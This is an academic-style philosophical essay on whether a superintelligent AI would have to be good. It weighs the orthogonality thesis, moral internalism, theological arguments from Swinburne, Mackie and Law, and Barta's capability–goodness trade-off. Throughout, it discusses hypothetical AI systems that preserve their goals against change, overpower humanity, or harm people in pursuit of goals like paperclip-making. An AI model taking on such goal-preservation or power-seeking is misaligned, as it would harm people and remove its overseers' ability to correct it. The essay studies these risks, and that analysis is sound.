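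Southan claims only that instrumental rationality by itself doesn't require machines to keep their goals. He accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and says he isn't predicting that machines will abandon theirs. He also finds it plausible that people will build machines that preserve their goals, since humans roughly do so themselves. So even if he is right, people who worry about AI can still expect many machines to keep their goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to study agents whose desires are selected at random, and finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires. A bias is enough to support that expectation, even though it is weaker than a requirement.

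### No Free Lunch

People who talk about "any level of intelligence" assume that intelligence comes in levels. Critics have questioned this, and some have also argued that nothing could be superior in every domain.

Suppose a machine sees two digits, each either 0 or 1, and has to predict a third. Whatever rule it uses, it will be right about exactly four of the eight three-digit sequences, because after any two digits its prediction fits one of the two possible continuations. If all eight sequences are equally likely, a superintelligence will do no better on average than someone guessing at random.

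In 1997 David Wolpert, who also proved the theorem about inference devices, and William Macready published the No Free Lunch theorems, which concern programs that look for the best of many options by trying them one at a time. All methods that never try the same option twice do equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options. A method that beats another on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

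Erik Hoel, who argued that no lone machine could conquer the world, thinks a broader principle of this kind makes superintelligence impossible. He argues that adapting to one environment makes an organism less fit for others, so nobody could create one that withstood heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, was hardier than a tardigrade and hunted better than a pack of orcas. He argues that adapting a neural network to one task likewise handicaps it at others, so specialists will always outcompete a machine that tries to do everything. Hoel first published this argument in 2017 and has since conceded that single systems now do very well at multiple tasks, but he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

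The theorems don't support this conclusion, because they give every possible problem the same weight, and nearly all possible problems are noise. Fewer than one in a million sequences of 1,000 binary digits can be produced by a program more than 20 digits shorter than the sequence. Real problems come from a world with regularities, where food tends to grow where it grew last year and a face looks much the same from one day to the next. If equal weighting were the right test, humans would be no better at solving problems than lizards. The theorems also don't apply to AIXI, because it gives more weight to simpler environments.

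Hoel says he doesn't want to rely directly on the theorems. The trade-offs he describes are real, but they need not stop a machine from improving at everything until it gets close to the best performance its resources allow. A good camera takes better pictures than a phone made in the same year, but a new phone still beats a snapshot camera, pocket calculator and road atlas from 1990. A superintelligence also has to beat only humans, while Hoel's organism has to beat every specialist at its own speciality.

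### One number or many

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to what they call the linear model, which holds that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and they think any way of weighting them to get a single score would be arbitrary.

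Suppose one system scores 9 for mathematics and 3 for finding its way around a building, while another scores 4 and 8. If both abilities count equally, the systems tie with an average of 6, so a slight change in the weights decides which one is more intelligent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a universal measure that adds up an agent's performance in all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. These are AIXI's weights, which depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, so the choice of language can change the ranking.

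Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few humans would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that such an error doesn't show a general lack of intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that humans lack it. A language model's high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that it has broad abilities, because such scores may not correlate with other abilities in machines even if they do in humans.

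A system can get different scores even on a single test. A language model takes a test through a harness, the software that passes it the questions and carries out its answers. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 puzzles with a harness that shows it only its last few moves, and 95 with one that also keeps notes for it. Both scores are correct, but each measures the model and the harness together. This fits the view that intelligence is relative to an environment, but it wouldn't be evidence that different abilities vary independently, since both scores come from the same test.

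The case against the linear model doesn't refute the idea of superintelligence. A third system that scored 90 for mathematics and 80 for finding its way around would score higher than both the others on any weighting. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires something close to this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that such a machine is less likely than one with a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities, and that humans will probably keep some advantages as long as machines work differently from brains. They may be right, but their prediction is about engineering and doesn't follow from the difficulty of choosing weights.

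The idea of an intelligence explosion is more vulnerable to the objection that no single quantity measures intelligence. If the objection is right, it makes no sense to say that intelligence will grow exponentially, although a more specific quantity might, such as the speed at which machines do research. "Human-level" AI is also a vague milestone, because a machine could go from being much worse than humans at some things to being much better at nearly everything without ever having a human mix of abilities.

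The possibility of uneven abilities also weakens Müller and Cannon's dilemma. They found it arbitrary that a machine could work out that it needs electricity but not that its goal isn't worth pursuing. A machine could have this mixture of abilities if its training rewarded planning, persuasion and engineering but not moral reflection. It might not count as a superintelligence, but Dung thinks an AI could plausibly overpower humanity if it were superior in some strategically important domains. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause "significant damage" if people designed or used it badly. Someone worried about such a machine can therefore make their case without the word "superintelligence", but has to give evidence that people are likely to build one.

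## Would an agent that knew what is right have to do it?

Häggström thinks a machine that cared only about winning at Go could agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and still not care. But philosophers since Plato have been drawn to the idea that nobody can really know an act is wrong and do it anyway. If so, a superintelligence might have to be good because it would know what goodness is.

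### Moral truth, knowledge and motivation

One of the clearest arguments for this conclusion comes from someone who doubts it. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, tested the orthogonality thesis against several objections, including one from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. As Dung reconstructs it, the objection goes roughly like this:

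1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks.
2. It is possible to know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

Philosophers call premise 3 moral internalism, and they call those who reject it externalists. In his reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström named this combination of views the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He admits that if the combination is true, most of his defence fails, because the paperclip maximiser would abandon paperclips once it had learnt what was right. He adds that we would then live in a "beautifully benign world", where the laws of nature guaranteed that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would strive for the good.

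Even so, a moral superintelligence might not be safe for humans. Häggström recalls that Bostrom's 2014 book considered what would happen if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells agents to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A machine that acted on it might turn all the matter it could reach into the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from that arrangement. Bostrom suggested a compromise for people who could still choose the machine's values, in which the machine would convert nearly all of the accessible universe but leave the Milky Way to us. Dung thinks that if human extinction really were morally best, we probably ought not to resist it. The argument therefore offers reassurance about human survival only with a further premise about what morality requires.

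### How much motivation is enough?

Internalists disagree about how closely judgement and motivation are connected. Many accept only a conditional version, on which a person who judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it *if* she meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet the condition. For example, a machine trained to make paperclips is unlikely to be psychologically normal.

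Many also allow that other motives can outweigh the moral one. A smoker who sincerely judges that she ought to quit for her children's sake may feel some pull towards quitting but still light another cigarette. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could feel some reluctance to kill people and kill them anyway.

Dung grants his opponents an unconditional internalism, as in premise 3. But under that premise, a moral judgement guarantees only some motivation, which a stronger desire could outweigh. To show that a superintelligence would act morally, the argument needs moral judgements to produce motivation that nothing else in the agent can outweigh. Häggström's wording is strong enough, since he requires an internalism that "compels" any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the true morality to act on it. That makes the argument valid, but the premise is now hard to believe, because its defender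 has to say that the smoker is insincere or that she would stop if she were cleverer.

Weaker forms of the premises are fairly popular. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 25.88% towards anti-realism. They split almost evenly on motivation, with 41.18% for internalism and 44.80% for externalism. The survey didn't ask whether anyone can know moral truths, but Dung says few philosophers now doubt that we can, if such truths exist.

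The argument needs both realism and internalism. If metaethicists' views on the two were independent, about 27% would accept both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. The two views are in tension because, if moral truths are as independent of us as truths about geology, it is puzzling that learning one should motivate everyone who learns it. Internalism is easier to explain if moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval, but people who hold that view usually doubt that there are independent moral truths for a machine to discover.

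Häggström called the objections in his original paper "far from conclusive". He later concluded that the Tall Order has some chance of being true, so it lowers the risk from superintelligence without removing it. For example, suppose someone puts the risk at 10% if the Tall Order is false, and gives the Tall Order a 20% chance of being true. Even if a moral machine would be perfectly safe, the risk falls only to 8%. One writer in *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, is inclined to accept a version of the objection but still thinks people should proceed as if the orthogonality thesis were true.

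### The professor who does not care

Dung's main reply is that internalism, even without conditions, doesn't have the consequences people expect. He starts from the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but is unmoved by it. An example would be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on why lying is wrong and gives her students wise advice about honesty, but lies without discomfort whenever it suits her. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples.

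Externalists see the professor as a counterexample to internalism. Internalists usually allow that she could exist but deny that she sincerely judges lying to be wrong. R. M. Hare would have said that she uses "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, meaning roughly what other people call wrong. Others say that she isn't fully competent with moral terms. On either account, she fails to make moral judgements because her words lack the right connection to her motives, and more intelligence wouldn't supply that connection.

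Dung concludes that internalism restricts what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't predict what anyone will do. Bachelors are necessarily unmarried, but a bachelor can still marry, and people then stop calling him a bachelor. Likewise, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, an internalist can infer only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

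His reply leaves the argument valid but removes the support for premise 2. If knowing that killing is wrong requires being motivated not to kill, a superintelligence could lack this knowledge even if it had learnt everything that evidence and reasoning can teach and wrote better ethics papers than any human. If such expertise is enough for moral knowledge, the professor has moral knowledge too, and premise 3 is false.

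Bostrom had allowed for such an agent in a passage quoted in *the domain of orthogonality*, where he wrote that an agent might have "impeccable instrumental rationality" and still lack some faculty that it needs to comprehend the moral facts fully. A machine without that faculty could still count as a superintelligence, even if humans have it, because the definition requires only that the machine be far better than humans in *virtually* all domains. A machine that didn't meet the definition could still be dangerous.

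A more ambitious internalist could say that seeing why killing is wrong takes intelligence, like seeing why a proof works, and that anyone who sees it will be motivated not to kill. On this view, the professor has missed something that a cleverer person would notice. This may be true, but it is now a claim about how minds develop rather than about what words mean, so it needs evidence.

### Learning morality along with everything else

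The philosopher Peter Railton offers evidence of this kind in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). He describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to "detect and respond appropriately to" the ethically relevant features of a situation. In a passage that Dung quotes, he suggests that this capacity may share a basis with the capacity to respond to evidence. If so, nobody could easily remove ethical sensitivity from a generally intelligent machine "without serious impairment" of its other abilities. A child who discovers that her brother cries when she takes his toy learns about harm, causes and other minds at the same time. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as a sign that ethical learning and other learning depend on each other.

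Railton can accept the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it, because he doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. But if machines normally acquire moral abilities on the way to superintelligence, a bad superintelligence may be unlikely, and any estimate of the danger depends on how likely one is.

Dung gives Railton the same answer he gives Müller and Cannon, that a machine could excel at moral reasoning without any motive to act on its conclusions. This is convincing if "respond appropriately" means reaching the right verdict. A con man, for example, has to be very sensitive to his victims' hopes and fears to exploit them. The answer is less convincing if responding appropriately includes acting on the verdict. Railton would then be suggesting that minds acquire some of their motives together with their abilities, which is close to what Dung says an opponent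 of the orthogonality thesis has to show.

Whether the suggestion is true of machines is an empirical question, and the evidence from psychopaths does little to answer it. Psychopaths have human brains, which evolved for life in groups. If their moral and cognitive deficits go together, that may be because both involve the same parts of the brain. A machine that learns about human distress from billions of pages of text may not need to feel any distress itself.

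Dung reports Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. Most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. However, many of those who left, including Einstein, were Jewish and had other reasons to leave and to hate the regime. Two German winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis. Even if scientific ability and decency are correlated among people, who share most of their emotions, the correlation might not extend to a machine that has none of those emotions.

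### Reasons without motives

Some philosophers take internalism to mean that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something *has a reason* to do it. This is a different claim, because people often have reasons that don't motivate them. A man with a rotten tooth has a reason to see a dentist even if he is too frightened to make an appointment. If moral knowledge brought only reasons, a superintelligence that knew killing was wrong would have a reason not to kill but might kill anyway, even though people could fairly criticise it for doing so.

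The missing step is the claim that a rational agent acts on the reasons it recognises. The best case for applying this to a superintelligence starts from an example by Derek Parfit. He imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much, that he will be the one who suffers it, and that the names of the days are only conventions. Most people still find his preference irrational.

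Some opponents of the orthogonality thesis argue that a mind far cleverer than ours would recognise any irrational preference it had and drop it. In the same way, it would see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. They add that a superintelligence would have to know a great deal of mathematics, even though we can't see numbers any more than we can see values. If it could discover mathematical truths by general reasoning, it would be strange for the same ability to fail with moral ones. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser doesn't answer this argument, because we can also imagine a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution, and nobody expects a superintelligence to do that.

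Unlike internalism alone, this argument explains why better thinking should lead to better goals. But Parfit's man has no false beliefs, and his preferences are consistent. Parfit used him for this reason to object to the view that any desires are rational if they are informed and coherent. If Parfit is right, an agent can avoid every mistake of fact and logic and still want something that it has decisive reason not to want. So "rational" can mean more than being good at reasoning, and it remains an open question whether a machine that was extremely good at reasoning would be rational in this fuller sense. We can't simply assume that it would be, because that is what the argument was supposed to prove.

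The comparison with mathematics is also weaker than it looks. A mathematical mistake may eventually lead to a contradiction or a practical failure, such as a collapsed bridge, but a machine that values only paperclips need never contradict itself, and its factories will work. Opponents can answer that people grasp some truths directly, such as that agony is bad, without checking for contradictions. That may be so, but everyone who has grasped that agony is bad has also felt pain and wanted it to stop, so it is hard to tell how much their intelligence contributed.

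### Swinburne on omniscience and goodness

Human beings often see what they have most reason to do and fail to do it, because they are tired, greedy or afraid. Richard Swinburne thinks that a being with no such weaknesses would always do what was best. Swinburne (2022), in *God's Moral Goodness*, uses this idea to derive God's goodness from his knowledge and power. In Bowen (2012), in *Swinburne on the Perfect Goodness of God*, there is a step-by-step version that Swinburne approved by email. Slightly simplified, it runs:

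1. An omniscient person knows which of the available acts is morally best.
2. A perfectly free person does whatever he believes to be morally best.
3. It is possible for one person to be both omniscient and perfectly free.
4. So any person who is both does what is morally best.

The full version allows for cases in which several acts are equally good or no act is best. For instance, if stars are good, God could always do better by creating more, so there is no best number to create. Swinburne says that in such a case a perfectly good God simply does something good.

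The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which Swinburne supports in his 2022 paper with a theory of motivation. He holds that believing an act to be good entails having some motivation to do it, and that believing it to be better than another act entails having more motivation to do it than the other. People sometimes act against these beliefs because they yield to "unchosen inclinations of a non-rational kind". An omnipotent being has no such inclinations, so none of its motivations conflict with its beliefs about what is good.

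Suppose that an agent does the act with the highest total M(a) + D(a), where M(a) is the motivation it gets from its belief about how good act a is, and D(a) is the pull of all its other desires towards a. If telling the truth has an M of 8, lying has an M of 5, and D is zero for both, the agent tells the truth. If fear then adds 4 to the D of lying, lying totals 9 and the agent lies. Swinburne's God has a D of zero for every act, so even a slight moral motive is enough to decide what he does.

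This repairs one weakness in the argument about superintelligence, that a moral motive might not be strong enough. It also avoids Dung's reply. Swinburne says that anyone who has the concept of moral goodness is inclined to do what he believes to be good, which sounds like the internalism that Dung found harmless. But an omniscient being must have the concept, because without it the being would lack some knowledge. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't guarantee that a machine would have the concept, and a paperclip maximiser's D isn't zero either, so the argument may work for God but not for the machine.

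### Murphy on reasons that do not require

Murphy (2022), in *God is Not Best-Acting*, replies that the argument doesn't work for God either. He accepts that if there were truths about what God morally ought to do, God would know them and Swinburne's argument would succeed. But he thinks there are no such truths.

Murphy distinguishes two kinds of reason. An agent has to act on a *requiring* reason unless it has a reason not to. If you see a child drowning in a pond, you have a requiring reason to pull her out. A *justifying* reason makes an act rational without making it irrational to do something else. If a film is funny, it makes sense to go and see it, but you don't need an excuse for staying at home. Murphy argues that the good of creatures gives God only justifying reasons, so God can rationally help them, but can also rationally choose not to, even with no reason to hold back. Knowing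 that God was perfectly rational therefore wouldn't be enough to predict that he would help.

To support this, Murphy reviews the main theories of why people have to care about each other's good. Followers of Hobbes say it is because people are vulnerable and depend on one another. Humeans appeal to human feelings, and Aristotelians to what counts as excellence in a member of our species. The most plausible Kantian argument is that each of us is only one person among others, so it would be arbitrary to value only oneself. None of these explanations applies to God, who isn't vulnerable, lacks human psychology, belongs to no species and isn't one person among others.

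Some reasons to help people might not apply to a superintelligence, because it wouldn't be human and might have no human feelings. It might depend on people for electricity and repairs at first, but any reasons based on this would disappear as it grew more powerful. But it would still be one agent among others, so the Kantian argument could apply to it. Murphy also considers the view that rational creatures have a value which gives every possible rational agent a reason to help them. He calls this view contentious, and especially implausible for God, since God is the source of whatever value creatures have. This last objection wouldn't apply to a machine built by humans, because it isn't the source of their value.

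Swinburne (2023), in *Response to Papers Critiquing "God's Moral Goodness"*, answers that the same general principles apply to God and to humans but require different things of them. He argues that parents have duties to their children partly because they caused them to exist, and that God is far more responsible than any parent for everyone's existence. He adds that promoting the well-being of rational creatures is part of what "morally good" means.

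The point about responsibility is a real argument, but it wouldn't apply to a superintelligence, which would be the creature, not the creator. The point about meaning is less helpful, because Murphy could agree that "morally good" means what Swinburne says it means and still deny that God has decisive reason to be morally good. Defining a word doesn't settle what an agent has reason to do, just as it didn't settle what Dung's amoralist would do.

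### Freedom for a machine with trained desires

Swinburne's God never had any unchosen inclinations to overcome, whereas training gives a machine desires before it can choose anything. This is true whether the machine desires to help people or to make paperclips.

Suppose somebody removed all the desires that training had given the machine. If Swinburne is right about motivation, the machine would do whatever it believed to be best. If Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, it would do nothing, like a chess program that can calculate the result of every move but has no preference between winning and losing. Perfect freedom would therefore make the machine good only if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, which is the point in dispute.

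A superintelligence might be able to remove its trained desires. But it would decide whether to do so based on the desires it already had, so a paperclip maximiser would normally keep them. Even if it could become free in Swinburne's sense, it would normally have no motive to do so.

*Fully Autonomous AI* challenges the common assumption that artificial agents can never become fully autonomous. It asks which law they would give themselves if they did, and whether that law would include respect for human beings. To choose a law for itself, an agent needs some standard, since without one it could only pick at random. If a trained desire supplies the standard, the agent isn't free in Swinburne's sense. If a moral truth supplies it, that truth must be able to move the agent, which raises the dispute about internalism again.

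However, trained desires wouldn't have to compete with morality. The philosopher Mark Wynn suggested that God may have preferences that don't depend only on how good things are, such as a fondness for the particular humans he created. Swinburne objects that a God with such preferences would inevitably act on them whenever he had no reason not to, which would make him less free. In a machine, preferences that only broke ties might be harmless. A machine with strong moral motives and a very weak desire for paperclips would make them only when it had no morally better option.

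A machine's desires could also change as it reflected on them. At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström pictures a machine's final goal as a point that can move through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, it always ends up at the goal that morality prescribes, wherever it starts. Häggström also considers a possibility in between, where the point can come to rest in only a limited number of places, and where it stops depends on where it starts. Developers couldn't then make every goal last, but the desires they trained into a machine would still affect which goal it settled on.

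## Can the greatest power and knowledge go together with perfect goodness?

Swinburne thought that perfect freedom and complete knowledge guarantee goodness. But other philosophers have argued that a being with unlimited power could not also be perfectly good. If a similar conflict arises for very powerful machines, nobody could build a superintelligence that was also good, however skilfully they trained it.

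### The logical problem of evil

In *Evil and Omnipotence*, Mackie argued that three beliefs of ordinary theists cannot all be true: that God is omnipotent, that God is wholly good, and that evil exists. These beliefs don't contradict each other on their own, so he added two principles about what the words mean: a good thing always eliminates evil as far as it can, and there are no limits to what an omnipotent thing can do. It follows that a good omnipotent being would eliminate evil completely.

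A good mother lets a doctor hurt her child with a needle only because she has no painless way to protect the child from measles. An omnipotent being would have one, so her example doesn't show that the first principle is too strong for such a being. Mackie thought that a being that had to use evil as a means to good would be subject to causal laws, which conflicts with what theists normally mean by omnipotence.

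However, some goods may logically require evil. Nobody can comfort a person in pain unless somebody is in pain. Mackie called pain a first-order evil, and sympathy and heroism second-order goods. He was willing to grant that these goods outweigh the pain they involve. But cruelty and cowardice are second-order evils, and if God cares most about second-order goods, he should care most about preventing their opposites. Theists usually blame these evils on human free will. Mackie replied that if a person can freely choose the good once, she could choose it every time without contradiction, so God could have made people who always freely choose the good.

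Alvin Plantinga answered this argument in *The Free Will Defence*. He could agree that people might always have chosen well, but deny that God could have arranged it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his example of Caesar, who could freely have decided not to cross the Rubicon. If God had made Caesar stay, he wouldn't have stayed freely, so only Caesar could bring about that free decision, just as only Plato could bring about his own free decision to write a dialogue.

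To show that Mackie's three propositions are consistent, a theist needs only one possible situation in which they are all true. Suppose that freedom is valuable enough to justify some wrongdoing, and that whichever free people God had created, some of them would have done wrong. If this situation is possible, the propositions don't contradict each other, even if the actual world is different.

The defence depends on the disputed view that nothing outside a free choice can determine it. Mackie thought this made free choices random, and he couldn't see why random choices should be so valuable. If people can instead act freely when their characters determine what they do, God could have given everyone a good character. Most philosophers nevertheless came to think that Mackie hadn't proved a contradiction, though some have recently revived arguments like his.

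Even if Mackie was right about God, his argument does not apply to a machine with finite power. Suppose such a machine cures a million people and leaves another million ill. It may not care about the second million, or it may have run out of medicine. We could rule out a shortage only if the machine's power were unlimited.

### The power to do wrong

Nelson Pike in 1969 and Wes Morriston in 2001 argued that the greatest power and perfect goodness would conflict even if nothing bad had ever happened. Theists have traditionally held that God cannot do wrong. Human beings can, so they seem to have a power that God lacks. Pike also worried that a being that could not do wrong might deserve no credit for never doing it.

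*Freedom, human and divine* (Mawson, 2005) quotes a dilemma from Morriston. If the ability to choose evil is a real power, an omnipotent being must have it. If it is only a liability to go wrong, then the freedom to choose between good and evil is bad to have, and theists can hardly use its value to explain why God permits evil. The second option is a problem for anyone who answers Mackie with Plantinga's free will defense.

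Mawson replies that the same ability can be a power for one agent and a liability for another. He retells Seneca's story of a captured Spartan boy who killed himself by running headlong into a wall to avoid slavery. The ability to do this was useful to the boy only because he had no better means of escape. Mawson thinks doing wrong is likewise useful only to someone who believes that she can't get what she wants by permissible means. God knows that he can always get what he wants permissibly, so the ability to do wrong would be no use to him.

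Morriston argues that it may be better to be unable to do evil, but that this may show only that the best possible being isn't omnipotent. Mawson says that we cannot tell powers from liabilities without asking which abilities it is good to have. He can ruin a dinner more easily than his wife can, but this doesn't make him the more powerful cook. The example is a good one, but it concerns an ability to fail by accident. A burglar who can open any safe on purpose has a power, whether or not it is good for him to have it. Mawson's view makes it much easier to reconcile the greatest power with perfect goodness, but partly because he uses "power" only for abilities that are good to have.

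Mawson's account of why people do wrong is also incomplete. He thinks they do it only as a means to something else, which they would pursue innocently if they could. This fits a thief who wants money, but not a sadist who wants an innocent person to suffer. More power won't give the sadist an innocent way to get that. Mawson says that nobody wants to do wrong for its own sake, but that doesn't rule out the sadist, who wants the suffering and doesn't care whether it is wrong. Similarly, a machine that wanted every atom in the universe to be part of a paperclip could not get what it wanted without using the atoms in human bodies. Unlimited power removes the need to do wrong only for agents whose goals are compatible with morality.

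### Agents that can't and agents that wouldn't

Mawson thinks it is confused to believe, as many people do, that a God who could do wrong but never does would be more powerful than one who cannot. In his view, an ability God could never exercise is no ability at all. For finite agents, being unable to do wrong is clearly different from never choosing to. A prisoner in a locked cell can't rob a bank while the lock holds, however much he would like to. A surgeon with a knife and an unconscious patient could easily kill the patient but never would, so the patient is safe for as long as the surgeon's character doesn't change.

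The argument from power counts only against the first kind of safety. Without her knife, the surgeon can't harm her patients, but she can't operate on them either. A machine that knew enough to design vaccines might also know enough to design a dangerous virus, and its makers might be unable to remove one ability without damaging the other. But a machine could have both abilities and only ever design vaccines. If Pike and Morriston are right, the most powerful agent possible would be able to do wrong, but it might never do so.

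Philosophers call this contingent goodness, meaning that the agent is good but could have been otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfect Goodness* reports Katherin Rogers's objection that people would have no basis for thinking such a God wouldn't turn bad one day. The entry replies that contingent facts can be known, and that God's goodness might be stable, so that if he has it at one time he has it at all times. On any view, a machine's goodness would be contingent, because its makers could have trained it differently. Whether it would also be stable depends on how the machine works.

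### The evil-god challenge

Even if power, knowledge and goodness can go together, evidence that a being is powerful and knowledgeable might give no reason to think it is good. The philosopher Stephen Law used this point against theism in 2010 and restated the argument in an interview in *Philosophers on God* (Law 2024).

Law asks people to imagine a god who is all-powerful, all-knowing and maximally evil. Many popular arguments for God, such as those from the existence of the universe or its apparent design, support this god equally well, because they argue for a creator without showing whether it is good or evil. Most people would dismiss the evil god as absurd, and Law thinks the amount of love and laughter in the world is enough reason to do so. He challenges theists to explain why the world's suffering isn't equally strong evidence against a good god.

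A theist can say that God permits cruelty for the sake of free will. Law answers that an evil god could permit kindness for the same reason, because without freedom nobody could be truly wicked. Such a god might also give parents children to love, since only loving parents suffer torment when a child dies. These explanations sound ridiculous, and Law asks why the theist's are any better.

Some explanations of why a good god would allow evil can't be reversed to explain why an evil god would allow good. Augustine thought that evil entered the world through original sin, and it is hard to imagine the reverse of that. Law accepts this but claims only a rough symmetry, and he adds that animals suffered for millions of years before there was anyone to sin. *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge* (2018) argues instead that the good in the world doesn't rule out an evil god, so Law has not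 shown that belief in one is unreasonable. This removes a premise from his argument, but it also makes the evil god harder to dismiss.

Page and Baker-Hytch, in *Meeting the evil god challenge*, accuse Law of trusting intuitions selectively. He relies on the widespread intuition that there is too much good in the world for an evil god to have made it. Many theists who share this intuition also find it obvious that the world contains far more good than evil, but Law gives that second intuition almost no weight. Law responds that even if there is more good than evil, there could still be enough of each to rule out both a good god and an evil one. By analogy, having ten times as much evidence against Santa Claus as against fairies wouldn't make it sensible to believe in fairies.

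Page and Baker-Hytch also argue that an evil god may be impossible. On an old theory, evil is a privation, the absence of some good that ought to be there. A bad eye, for instance, fails to do what eyes are for. If being bad always means falling short of a good standard, nothing could be wholly evil and also the ultimate source of everything else. They think this theory is fairly plausible, though not certain, and that the more probable it is, the less probable an evil god is.

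How much this helps theists depends on how probable the privation theory is. Suppose the two gods would be equally probable if the theory were false, and that the theory has a 40% chance of being true and doesn't affect the probability of the good god. Then the evil god is 60% as probable as the good one. If the chance of an evil god is one in a million, the chance of a good god is only one in 600,000. If the theory were 99% likely to be true, the good god would be 100 times as probable as the evil one, but few people are that sure of any theory of evil.

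Like Swinburne, others have looked for an asymmetry in how moral beliefs motivate. *Moral motivation and the evil-god challenge* (2021) defends the challenge against two objections of this kind, but finds a different asymmetry that favours theism over the evil-god hypothesis.

Even if the theists were right, little of this would reassure anyone about a machine. Page and Baker-Hytch list good assassins among the things that can be good of their kind, and an efficient paperclip maximiser would also be good of its kind. The privation theory excludes a wholly evil source of everything, but no machine would be the source of everything. Law's point about design arguments applies more easily to machines. Proving hard theorems and designing better engines would show that a machine is able and knowledgeable, but a cruel machine could do both.

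### The best on every scale

Walter Barta's unpublished draft *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence* (2023) applies the theological problem to machines. It replaces the three "omni" attributes with three that a physical thing might have. A godlike superintelligence would be as capable, as knowledgeable and as well aligned (roughly, as good) as possible. Barta argues that these attributes probably conflict, so that no such machine can exist.

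His argument uses the idea of a Pareto frontier, which consists of the designs that no other design dominates (matches in every respect and beats in at least one). Suppose there are three possible machines, each with a score out of ten for capability and another for goodness:

- A scores (10, 6).
- B scores (8, 9).
- C scores (7, 7).

B scores higher than C on both capability and goodness, so C isn't on the frontier. A and B are on it because A is more capable and B scores higher on goodness. Moving from A to B gains three points of goodness but loses two of capability, and no machine has the top score for both.

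Suppose someone discovers a fourth design, D, which scores (10, 9). It dominates the other three, so it is the only design on the frontier, and the most capable machine is also the best behaved. The definition of the frontier hasn't changed, so whether capability and goodness conflict depends on which designs are possible, which is an empirical question.

Barta accepts that the greatest power and knowledge could in principle go together with perfect goodness. His argument also needs the premise that, at the frontier, at least some capability requires giving up some goodness. He supports this premise by claiming that a trade-off should be the default assumption until someone proves there is none.

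### Is a trade-off the default?

Barta's first reason is that a single example would prove that there is a trade-off, whereas a proof that there is none would have to cover every case. This is true, but it shows only that a trade-off would be easier to prove, not that it is more likely. Similarly, a single even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes would disprove Goldbach's conjecture, but nobody assumes by default that such a number exists. Most mathematicians think it doesn't, although they can't prove it.

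He also argues that in physical systems every variable affects every other, so two of them would reach their best values together only in special circumstances. But improving one variable can also improve another. Better brakes, for example, make a train safer and let it run faster. A machine that understood people better might be more capable and better at avoiding harm, but it might also be better at deceiving them.

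Barta compares his limit with others in engineering. No process makes a perfectly pure material, no heat engine is 100% efficient, and no particle accelerator brings matter to the speed of light. Each of these limits applies to a single quantity, and they don't show that raising one quantity lowers another.

His best reason is that engineers seldom find a design that is best in two respects at once. It may seem so partly because they notice problems with trade-offs more than problems without them, but exact optima probably do seldom coincide. Suppose a designer sets a dial to x, and the machine scores 10 − (x − 3)² for capability and 10 − (x − 3.1)² for goodness. Capability is highest at 3 and goodness at 3.1, so there is a trade-off. But with the dial at 3, the machine scores 10 for capability and 9.99 for goodness. So even if some trade-off is the default, we can't infer how large it is.

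Barta adds four scenarios in which knowledge or power might destroy goodness. In the first, observing the last undiscovered particle takes so much energy that it destroys the observer. In the second, a machine concludes that there are no moral truths and gives up morality. In the third, more efficient ways of surviving crowd out kindness. In the fourth, a machine decides that morality is only for the weak. Barta says that each deserves some credence because nobody can strictly disprove it, and that only one has to be true. But a scenario that nobody can disprove may still be very improbable. If each of the four has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one is true is at most 4%. The first also threatens only a machine that insists on knowing everything, and a machine that left the last particle alone could still know far more than any human.

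Barta concludes that people should demand "airtight proof of conceptual possibility" before letting anyone try to create a superintelligence. There may be good reasons to stop people from trying, but this is the wrong proof to ask for, because a good superintelligence, like the paperclip maximiser, could be conceivable without being what anyone builds.

### Perfect or good enough

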